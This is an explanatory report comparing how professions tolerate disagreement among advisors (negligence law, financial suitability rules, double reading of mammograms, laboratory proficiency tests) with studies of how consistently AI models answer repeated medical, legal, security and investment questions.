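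The *Bolam* test, as restated in the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), is whether the doctor followed "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical opinion". Courts use it well beyond medicine, and isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a case note for surveyors, describes it as the accepted test of negligence in every profession.

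A responsible body of opinion doesn't have to be the majority. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, Lord Scarman held that a patient cannot win just by showing that competent doctors thought a decision wrong, if equally competent doctors supported it. Showing that later events proved an operation unnecessary isn't enough either. The main limit comes from *Bolitho* (1997), where the House of Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that is "incapable of withstanding logical analysis". The Supreme Court expects this to be rare. isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* explains that a judge must be satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible", so testimony from a few colleagues is not enough on its own to defend a doctor.

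*McCulloch* shows how much disagreement the test protects. In 2012 Neil McCulloch was in a Scottish hospital after repeated chest pains. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, did not suggest an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because McCulloch was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He went home three days later and died after a cardiac arrest the next day. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, some doctors would have prescribed the drug, but a responsible body of opinion supported Dr Labinjoh. The court held unanimously that she had not been negligent in not telling him about it.

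The judges gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments. If a doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion agrees in ruling out the other six, the doctor has to explain only those four. Another doctor might reasonably offer the same patient a different four. The family's lawyers objected that what patients learn would then depend on which doctor they saw. The court replied that the alternative would make doctors describe treatments they thought inappropriate, overload patients with information and leave doctors unsure what the law required. Those are real problems, but so is the one the lawyers described, since a patient can hardly ask about an option that nobody has mentioned.

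The law is stricter about risks. Since the *Montgomery* case in 2015, doctors have had to take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment, even if a responsible body of doctors would not mention them.

Many American states have a similar rule, under which a doctor may choose a treatment that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's highest court required support from a "considerable number" of respected practitioners but did not say how many.

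Appeal courts give judges similar latitude. They decide questions of law afresh, but a US appeal court may not overturn a sentence merely because it would have chosen a different one. The US Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) that an appeal court may not reject a trial judge's finding of fact if the evidence could reasonably support either that finding or a different one. In *McCulloch*, the judges settled the legal test themselves but saw no basis for overturning the lower courts' decision that Dr Labinjoh had not been negligent.

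None of these rules is designed to make advisors agree more often. A court applies the *Bolam* test only after somebody has been harmed and has sued, and it compares the doctor's decision with what other doctors would have done, not with what the same doctor did last time. If responsible surgeons would defend both recommendations Dr Ames gave on the same knee six months apart, neither was negligent. The law therefore tolerates occasion noise as readily as disagreement between colleagues, as long as every answer is defensible.

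### Advice with reasons attached

Financial regulators focus on how an adviser reaches a recommendation. Under eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, a US rule published in 2019, a broker must exercise "reasonable diligence, care, and skill" and have a "reasonable basis to believe" that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest. The broker must base that judgment on the customer's profile, which includes age, tax status, other investments, experience, time horizon and risk tolerance. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also expect brokers to consider reasonably available alternatives, according to the *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care*. The SEC's adopting release, which govinfo publishes, added duties to make and keep records. Two brokers can recommend different portfolios to the same person and both comply.

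European rules require more explanation. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, a firm must give each retail client a report that outlines the advice and explains how it suits the client's objectives, circumstances, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. Better Regulation's *Suitability report* (2019) reproduces official guidance that firms may not use tick-boxes or generalities and must give reasons specific to the client. A firm that gives advice through software has the same duty, and its responsibility "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system".

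In the European rules, consistency refers to what clients say about themselves. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, gives the example of a client with a cautious risk profile and ambitious investment objectives. The firm should notice the contradiction and contact the client to resolve it. Two advisers are then less likely to start from different facts, but they may still draw different conclusions from the same facts.

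Both sets of rules make it harder for an adviser to keep changing their recommendations to one client. A European firm that recommends selling one investment to buy another must be able to show that the benefits outweigh the costs, and an American broker must have reason to believe that a series of trades is not excessive. These requirements are the closest the rules come to a standard of intra-rater agreement, but they protect only people who already have investments, not a new client who would have received different advice on another day.

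Written reasons are unlikely, on their own, to bring advisers closer together. The Canadian institutions studied by Foerster and colleagues recorded many of the facts that the American rule lists, yet those facts explained little of the difference between clients' portfolios. In the invented example of the widow, Mr Lund could support his 45% and Ms Marsh her 60% with careful reports written for her case. A duty to give reasons can expose an adviser who has none, but a supervisor who reads one file at a time will not see that a colleague has argued equally well for different advice.

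In November 2026 the European Parliament rejected a directive that would have required fund managers to prove that they deliver value for money, according to *EU Friday*, a lobbyist's newsletter critical of the vote (Mulder 2026). The fund industry's association had objected that firms selling across borders would face a different regime under each national supervisor. The directive was aimed at costs and conflicts of interest, and even if passed, it would not have required two advisers to give the same client similar advice.

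### A second reader

Breast screening programmes expect some disagreement between readers and make use of it. In Germany and many other countries, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the disputed ones, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. This may not make the readers more consistent, but it gives each woman one decision, and a disagreement prompts a closer look at her scan. The extra attention is sensible because the English screening data showed that readers disagree more often about women who have cancer.

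Danish screening data provide good evidence that this improves accuracy. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 mammograms taken in one region of Denmark between 2014 and 2018. The first reader alone had a *sensitivity* of 63.7%, which is the share of women flagged among those who had cancer or developed it within two years. Two readers with arbitration reached 73.9%, catching about ten more of every 100 such women. *Specificity*, the share of healthy women correctly not flagged, was 97.8% for the first reader and 97.9% for the combined reading, so false alarms did not increase.

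A second reader helps only when the two make different mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes 69 cancers that were found at screening but did not get an AI system's highest risk score. For 21 of them, only one of the two radiologists had noticed the cancer. If either reader was equally likely to be the one who noticed, a single radiologist would have missed about ten of the 69. Double reading can't help when both readers miss the cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

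European guidelines recommend double reading, but a shortage of breast radiologists makes it hard to sustain, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether every mammogram needs two human readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

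The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. They occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. That is roughly 82 women against 93, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the double-reading group's, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a difference this small could easily be chance.

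| Programme and method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, first reader alone | 63.7% | 97.8% |
| Denmark, two readers with arbitration | 73.9% | 97.9% |
| Sweden, standard double reading | 73.8% | 98.5% |
| Sweden, AI support with one or two readers | 80.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity in Sweden was statistically significant, but it did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread from where they began. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a difference in the same direction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and false positives at 1.5% in both groups.

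The trial makes it hard to defend a rule that two radiologists must read every scan, since the AI group did at least as well with fewer readings. It doesn't show that one radiologist is enough without the software, and it can't separate the effect of sending the riskiest scans to two readers from the effect of the software's help with detection. Gommers and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often radiologists agreed, so the trial doesn't show whether AI support made them more consistent.

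It also makes more women depend on the same software. If the software gives a cancer a low score, the woman loses her second reader, and the same kind of cancer will probably get a low score next time. The Norwegian figures suggest that if a programme gave a second reader only to scans with the top score, the single radiologist reading the rest would miss about ten of the 949 cancers found at screening, or about 1%. The Swedish results suggest that the gains elsewhere outweigh a loss of that size. Another approach is to keep both radiologists and add AI as a third reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, scans above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this did better than the conventional arrangement. It finds cancers that both radiologists missed, but it doesn't relieve the shortage of radiologists.

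### Tests with known answers

Laboratories have the most explicit numerical standards. Congress passed a law in 1988 to ensure accurate and reliable testing, and since 1992 US laboratories that carry out moderately or highly complex tests have had to enrol in *proficiency testing*, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). An approved programme sends each laboratory samples and grades its results as right or wrong.

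The eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests* requires laboratories to score at least 80% on most tests, from bacteriology to routine chemistry. It requires 100% for identifying blood groups and for checking that donated blood is compatible with a patient's, presumably because a mistake there can kill. A laboratory that fails once has to train its staff and correct the problem. Failing twice in a row, or in two of three rounds, counts as "unsuccessful performance".

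These marks measure correctness, but they also guarantee some consistency. If two laboratories each get at least 80% of the same samples right, they must both be right on at least 60% of them, and so agree on at least that many. A pass mark of 90% guarantees at least 80% agreement, and a pass mark of 100% guarantees complete agreement. This works only because the samples have known answers.

Most of the tests apply to laboratories, but people who read Pap smears, the slides used to screen for cervical cancer, have to pass individually. Every year each reader examines ten slides in no more than two hours and must score at least 90%. Those who fail take another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the reader needs extra training, and someone must re-examine their slides until they pass a 20-slide test. Anyone who fails that test must stop reading Pap smears at once and can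 resume only after at least 35 hours of further education and passing another 20-slide test.

With only ten slides, luck affects who passes. If every slide counts equally, a reader who is right 90% of the time will fail about one test in four, and a reader who is right only 80% of the time will pass more than one in three. The retests reduce the harm from an unlucky failure, but they don't catch a weak reader who passes the first time.

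The scheme also leaves out some of the hardest judgments, because Pap smears are the only part of pathology in the federal tests. Pathologists face no such exam for reading breast biopsies, and one would be hard to set for atypia because even the specialists on B-Path's panel sometimes disagreed before they conferred. Numerical pass marks are easiest to set where a right answer exists, which tends to be where advisors already agree most.

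It is hard to establish whether proficiency testing makes laboratories more accurate, because every laboratory that does this kind of work has to take part, leaving no obvious untested group for comparison. A good score may also overstate everyday performance if staff know which samples are tests and handle them more carefully. Congress has had to legislate about laboratories that send their test samples to another laboratory.

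Radiologists more often check one another's ordinary work. In the American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme, a radiologist who compares a patient's new scan with an old one also scores a colleague's report on the old one. This takes little extra time and covers real cases, but it shares the weaknesses of the pathology reviews described earlier. The reviewer can see what the colleague wrote, and a low discrepancy rate in routine cases doesn't guarantee that colleagues would agree on hard ones.

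| Profession | Device | What it tolerates | Who checks | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other professionals | Negligence law | Any answer that a responsible body of peers would defend | A court, after a claim | None |
| US trial judges | Deferential appeal | Different reasonable sentences and findings of fact | An appeal court | None that binds |
| Brokers and investment firms | Reasoned, documented advice | Different recommendations, each with a reasonable basis | The firm and its regulator | None |
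| Breast radiologists | Double reading with arbitration | Disagreement between readers, but one final decision | A second reader, then an arbitrator or conference | Two readers per scan |
| US laboratories | Proficiency testing | Some wrong answers, but none on blood groups | An approved testing programme | 80% for most tests, 100% for blood groups |
| US Pap smear readers | Annual slide test | About one error in ten slides | An approved testing programme | 90% |
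| Radiologists in general | Peer review | Whatever discrepancy rate the department accepts | A colleague | None fixed |

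## Does an AI advisor give the same answer when asked again?

Professions seldom check whether an advisor would answer the same case the same way twice. Researchers have checked this for AI models by asking them the same medical, legal, financial and computer security questions in separate sessions. The models mostly repeat their answers when a question has a clear answer, but on close decisions some of them choose almost at random.

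### How identical prompts lead to different advice

As described earlier, a language model writes its reply one token at a time and draws each token at random. Before each draw it calculates a score for every token it could write next. It then turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the *temperature*, T:

probability of a token = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

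Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient should go back on a blood thinner, and the reply so far reads "I would". At a temperature of 1, the next word is "restart" with a probability of 60% and "wait" with a probability of 40%, so about four in ten sessions continue with "wait". Halving the temperature squares the odds of "restart", from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1, which raises its probability to 69%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which here is "restart".

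Always picking the highest-scoring next word ought to make a model's replies to the same question identical, but often it doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Companies run their models on shared servers that process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If "restart" and "wait" have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which word the model picks.

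*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variation in its temperature-zero results to causes of this kind. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) adds that two requests may reach servers with different hardware, though outsiders can't be sure because the companies keep the details private. Users often can't choose the temperature anyway. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any request to set it and DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning mode ignores the setting.

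Once two replies differ by a word, they can drift further apart, because the probabilities for each token depend on all the tokens before it. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives two runs more chances to diverge and a small difference more text in which to grow. If two runs had a one in a thousand chance of diverging at each token, the chance that they had diverged would be about 10% after 100 tokens and 86% after 2,000. One run might then focus on the patient's risk of a stroke, and the other on the ulcer that has barely healed. Both can still give the same advice, since a long analysis may weigh both risks whichever comes first.

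When weeks pass between sessions, the provider may also have changed the model without changing its name. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.7% of its test cases right in March 2026 and 98.5% of the same test cases right in April. Its authors promote a rule engine that competes with language models.

### Close decisions in hospital

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four short cases to six models in March and April 2025. They picked decisions on which guidelines give limited direction and hospital doctors are known to differ:

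- whether to transfuse a heart failure patient whose haemoglobin is just below the usual threshold
- whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer
- whether to send home a pneumonia patient whose kidney test has worsened slightly
- whether to "bridge" a patient with a second blood thinner while she stops her usual one for a procedure

The researchers gave each model each case in five fresh sessions at its default settings. They recorded every reply as a yes or a no, however tentative it was. For each set of five sessions, the table shows the share of replies that matched the majority answer.

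| Model | Transfuse? | Restart? | Discharge? | Bridge? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| o1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Grok 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

These shares make the models look more consistent than they are, because the majority share of five yes-or-no answers can't fall below 0.6. At least three of the answers must match. Five coin tosses have 32 equally likely sequences, of which 2 split 5–0, 10 split 4–1 and 20 split 3–2. The majority share for coin tosses therefore averages (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) ÷ 32, or about 0.69, and Grok 3's average was 0.65. Grok 3's scores give no sign that it was steadier than a coin, though four cases are too few to prove that it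 wasn't. As a group, the models were much more consistent than chance. All five answers matched in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and case, compared with the one or two expected from coin tosses.

A doctor who is thinking of asking again needs to know the pairwise disagreement. If a model gives its more common answer in a share p of sessions, two sessions conflict when the first gives the common answer and the second the rarer one, or the reverse:

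pairwise disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

A majority share of 0.6 therefore means 48% disagreement, 0.8 means 32%, and 0.95 means 9.5%. The formula treats p as the share over a very large number of sessions. With only a few, it underestimates disagreement because it in effect pairs some sessions with themselves, so it is better to count the pairs directly. Five sessions form ten pairs, of which four conflict after a 4–1 split and six after a 3–2 split. Across all of Landon's models and cases, 60 of the 240 pairs conflicted, so a doctor who gave the same model the same case twice would have received opposite recommendations about a quarter of the time.

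Grok 3 wrote by far the longest replies, which fits the idea that long reasoning magnifies small differences, though one model is weak evidence. OpenEvidence, a service trained on biomedical literature, gave short, firm answers that never varied. A doctor could easily have mistaken that firmness for certainty, and none of the six models pointed out that the cases were uncertain.

### Close decisions in court

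Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used far more cases: 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had o1 condense each case into five paragraphs, changing the names and presenting the best arguments for both sides as equally strong. They then asked each of three models 20 times per case, at temperature zero, which side should win. They classed a case as unstable for a model if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

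| Model | Unstable questions | Pairwise disagreement over all 500 questions | Answers matching the court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | between 1% and 6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | between 4% and 23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | between 5% and 27% | 46.4% |

The chance that a second answer will differ is much lower than the share of unstable questions. Twenty answers to a question form 190 pairs. If one answer differs from the rest, 19 pairs conflict (10%), and if the answers split evenly, 100 do (53%). Multiplying these two percentages by the share of unstable questions gives the ranges in the third column. The true figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are probably well below the top of their ranges, because a disproportionate number of their unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers.

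A legal expert compared pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments. In one case about commercial speech, all three models sometimes answered that a restriction went no further than necessary and sometimes that it went too far.

A lawyer could not have predicted from the case alone which questions a model would answer inconsistently. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models. That is about twice the number expected by chance, so some cases were harder for every model, but most of the instability was specific to particular models.

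Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, which reasons at length and has its temperature fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 (28%). GPT-4o was unstable more often even with its temperature set to zero, so reasoning at length doesn't always make a model less consistent and may sometimes help.

Models answer more consistently when the law has one correct answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 eight versions of a dispute over which state's law should govern a car accident. It chose the legally correct state in every run, as did Gemini 3 Pro. The result doesn't show how these newer models would handle the split appeals, because each version of the dispute was designed to have a correct outcome.

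### Newer models and other questions

Newer releases have replaced all the general-purpose models in the hospital and appeal tests: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, and Grok 3. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either test on the newer models. The best substitutes are studies that asked models other questions repeatedly.

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* comes closest to the hospital test because it tested treatment recommendations. Four models each received 107 cases of liver, bile-duct or pancreatic cancer four times. The later recommendations differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o.

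*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found steadier answers to patients' questions about lung and breathing problems. The study asked 150 questions twice and judged whether the two answers were clinically consistent. ChatGPT-5.5 contradicted itself outright on one question and Grok 4.1 on five. Grok 4.1 also gave seriously different advice about how urgently to seek care on eight questions, or about one in 19.

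Consistency also depends on the format of the question. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* tested models on questions about the blood disorder thalassaemia. The models were fairly consistent across sessions on questions with a single correct option. They were less consistent on multiple-choice questions, presumably because selecting several options gives a model more ways to differ from its earlier answer.

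| Questions | What counted as consistent | Most consistent model | Least consistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment (107 cases) | Same recommendation as in the first session | Gemini 3 Pro, 87% | GPT-4o, 70% |
| Lung and breathing problems (150) | No clinically meaningful difference | ChatGPT-5.5, 94% | Grok 4.1, 85% |
| Thalassaemia, multiple-choice | Same answer across sessions | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, 84% | DeepSeek-V3.2, 72% |
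| Security and privacy (270) | Replies support each other on average | Llama 4, 97% | Qwen 3, 90% |

The last row comes from *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, in which Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions that real users had typed into chatbots, putting each question to each model ten times. Software compared the key sentences of every pair of replies, and a question passed if the average score was above the halfway mark. This standard is lenient because a question could pass even if some pairs of replies conflicted. Asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude Opus 4.7 replied in one session that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

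A model with a good average score can also vary widely on a single case. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* scored replies to 54 cases in three rounds. GPT-5.1's average was unremarkable, but its score on one case changed by 11 points out of 15 between rounds.

Chacón Sartori found similar variation in a more dangerous setting, conversations with a person in distress. One model played the person, in Mexican Spanish, and another scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 19 measures. On the typical measure, Claude Opus 4.7 varied least of the three chatbots over five repeats. Yet its score for offering crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10, so the same person might get a nearly complete referral in one conversation and almost none in the next. In another scenario, where an elderly user mentions childhood abuse and then changes the subject,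 DeepSeek V4 Pro brought the abuse up again in three of ten repeats. The model playing the user improvised its lines, however, so those lines may have caused some of the variation.

There is less evidence on investment. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three models fill in a broker's seven-question risk questionnaire 100 times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers hardly varied, and GPT-4o's varied most. The models generally answered as long-term investors, but in seven of its 100 runs GPT-4o gave an investment period of five years or less. The prompt told the models to answer as investors, so the results don't show how consistently they would advise a client. All three models have also since been superseded.

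### Does a steady answer mean a right answer?

Research gives only weak support for trusting an AI's answer more because it stays the same when the question is repeated. Shyr and colleagues compared the repeatability of ChatGPT-4's answers to 518 medical exam questions with doctors' earlier judgments of whether its diagnoses were correct. They used two measures of repeatability, one based on the overall meaning of the replies and the other on the model's token probabilities. Under four of the five prompts, the answers were no more repeatable when the diagnosis was right than when it was wrong. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning from symptoms and signs, one of the two measures was higher for correct diagnoses. Neither measure sorts replies by the action they recommend, so the study does not show whether a consistent recommendation is more often right.

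Comparisons between models are no more reassuring. In the security study, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 4 the lowest quality score of the five models, 6.7 out of 10 against 8.7 for GPT-5.5, although it was the most consistent. Gemini 3 Pro's cancer recommendations were far steadier than GPT-4o's but matched the hospital team's decision less often, in 67% of cases against 73%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on a quarter as many appeals as GPT-4o and agreed with the courts no more often. (Neither a hospital team nor a divided court is an infallible reference standard.)

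Some models repeated plain mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharging the pneumonia patient in all five sessions, and it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. In *Confidently Wrong*, Claude Opus 4.6 declared one eligible applicant ineligible in all three runs, while GPT-5-mini got the same case right once and wrong twice. An applicant who asked GPT-5-mini twice would probably have received conflicting answers and had a reason to check, but one who asked Claude Opus 4.6 twice would have received the same wrong answer both times.

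### Has consistency risen with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues provide the longest comparison over time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as *agents*, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Each agent attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, its consistency score is (2p − 1)², which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when every attempt has the same result. Because (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the score equals 1 minus twice the pairwise disagreement. (An early preprint used a faulty formula that gave a score of zero to any task without unanimous results, so its published consistency figures are too low.)

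Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which carries the corrected results, lists consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87 for the agents. At those scores, two attempts at the same task disagree 6.5% to 22.5% of the time, or about 8% to 28% after correcting for the small sample of five attempts per task. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy has climbed steadily while reliability, which they define to include consistency, has improved only a little. Most of the gain came on the customer service tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

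The tracker's figures are slightly more encouraging than that conclusion. The four agents that succeed at least 74% of the time score 0.81 or higher for consistency, and the other eleven score 0.80 or lower. This is partly because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. The same is true of an agent that nearly always fails. The least accurate agent succeeds only 17% of the time but still scores 0.80.

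Greater accuracy should therefore make models more consistent on questions that have a right answer, such as what refund the tax rules allow. It won't necessarily do so for close decisions, because there may be no single correct recommendation. The few direct comparisons of old and new models on medical advice have mixed results. GPT-5.2 was more consistent than GPT-4o on the cancer cases. But *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* found no clear difference on questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery. GPT-4o earned the top consistency score on 80% of the questions and GPT-5.2 on 67%, with overlapping margins of error. When the researchers supplied the relevant guidelines with each question, the figures were 78% for GPT-4o and 80% for GPT-5.2.

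## What changes AI advice when the person's situation has not changed?

The tests in the previous section repeated a prompt word for word, but people rarely do that when they return to a chatbot. They describe the same problem differently, the chatbot may have stored notes about them, and the provider may have replaced the model. They may also answer a standard question differently. In financial advice, a new answer to one question about risk can change the recommendation far more than repeating the prompt does.

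### One question about risk

Advisers commonly ask clients how much investment risk they are willing to take, and people do not answer consistently. In the US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, 3,712 people chose one of four statements about how much financial risk they would take, from none to substantial, in 2007 and again in 2009. The second time, 41% chose a different statement. The 2008 financial crisis probably changed some minds, although the average answer hardly moved. In a Swiss and German laboratory study with no crisis in between, about a third of people changed their answer by at least two points on a scale of 0 to 10 within six months.

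*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how these changes affect AI advice. In October 2026, the researchers gave seven models the profiles of 800 households from the survey and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. Each profile listed the person's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and answer to the risk question. Each model advised each household once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with all other facts kept at their 2007 values. For the first 200 households, the researchers also sent each prompt again unchanged.

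The table shows the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points:

| Model | Same prompt twice | 2007 answer and 2009 answer, all households | Only households whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
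| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |

Most households gave the same answer in both years, so their two prompts were identical, which lowers the averages for all households. A client with $100,000 whose answer did change would typically have been told to move $24,000 to $35,000 into or out of stocks. Neither setting the temperature to zero nor rewriting the prompt in three ways, for example by telling the model to act in the client's best interest, made much difference to these swings.

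The swings were about twice as large for people under 40 (20 points on average) as for people 60 and over (10 points). Younger people changed their answers more often. The same change in answers also shifted the models' advice more for younger clients, because the models limited the share of stocks they recommended to older clients, regardless of how much risk those clients said they would accept.

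### How far should an unreliable answer move the advice?

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, can be used to estimate how much weight to give an answer that people do not repeat reliably. The answers from 2007 and 2009 have a correlation of 0.47, which suggests that 47% of the variation in answers comes from real differences in attitude and 53% from noise. Age, income and the other facts in the profile predict 21 of those 47 percentage points. The other 26 points and the 53 from noise make up the 79% of variation that the facts do not predict. If a client's answer differs from what the facts predict, about a third of the difference (26 ÷ 79) is therefore likely to reflect the client's attitude.

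As a formula, let x be the client's answer, m the answer that the facts predict, r the reliability of the answer and R² the share of its variation that the facts predict. Then

estimated attitude = m + w × (x − m)

w = (r − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

Suppose the four statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and a client's facts predict an answer of 2. If she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude is about 2.3. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its recommended stock allocation by about 27 points per level. If it had discounted her answer this way, the 3 would have added about 9 points instead of 27.

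By this standard, Bakshi and colleagues calculated, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. The standard doesn't require anyone to know the right portfolio, because it takes each model's own view of how attitude should affect advice and corrects only for the unreliable answer. But it does need five assumptions:

- The answer equals the client's attitude plus noise, and the noise does not depend on the attitude.
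- The noise does not depend on the client's age, wealth or other facts.
- Each step in the answer moves a model's advice by the same amount.
- The correlation between the two years measures the answer's reliability, so people's attitudes did not really change in between.
- When the prompt describes the answer as very reliable, the model responds to it as it would to the client's true attitude.

The last two are the hardest to defend. The crisis may have given some people good reason to become more cautious, in which case the answers were more reliable than they look. If reliability was 0.57, as in the laboratory study, the models' advice moved 1.8 to 2.4 times as far as it should have. If it was 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, that ratio falls to between 1.3 and 1.5 for six models and to about 1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

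The fifth assumption comes from a test of whether the models were already discounting the answer. The researchers added a line to the prompt saying that people nearly always repeat their answers to this question. A model that had been applying the correct discount should then have responded about three times as strongly. Five models hardly changed, and the two Claude models responded only somewhat more strongly. But a model could have ignored the line and kept discounting, so the test can't prove that the models took the original answers at face value. The claim that the swings in the table are excessive depends on these assumptions, although the swings themselves do not.

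### Warning the model, or asking the client

The easiest remedy is to tell the model about the problem. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that the answer was not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement two years later. This reduced the average swing by 4 to 9 points for six of the models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The warning also changed the advice. The average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 points for clients who had chosen the two riskiest statements. The models moved everyone towards a similar middle, whereas the formula pulls extreme answers towards what each client's own facts predict. The models' shift may help a client who ticked the wrong box, but a client who meant to refuse all risk would be advised to put more than a fifth of her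 savings in stocks.

In the laboratory sample, the researchers gave the models each person's answers to three more questions, about how likely they were to buy particular investments. The swings shrank for most models, but so did the differences between clients, and the advice became more cautious overall. A different set of questions might work better. If three questions each measured the same attitude with a reliability of 0.47, their average would have a reliability of 0.73, but this audit did not test such a set.

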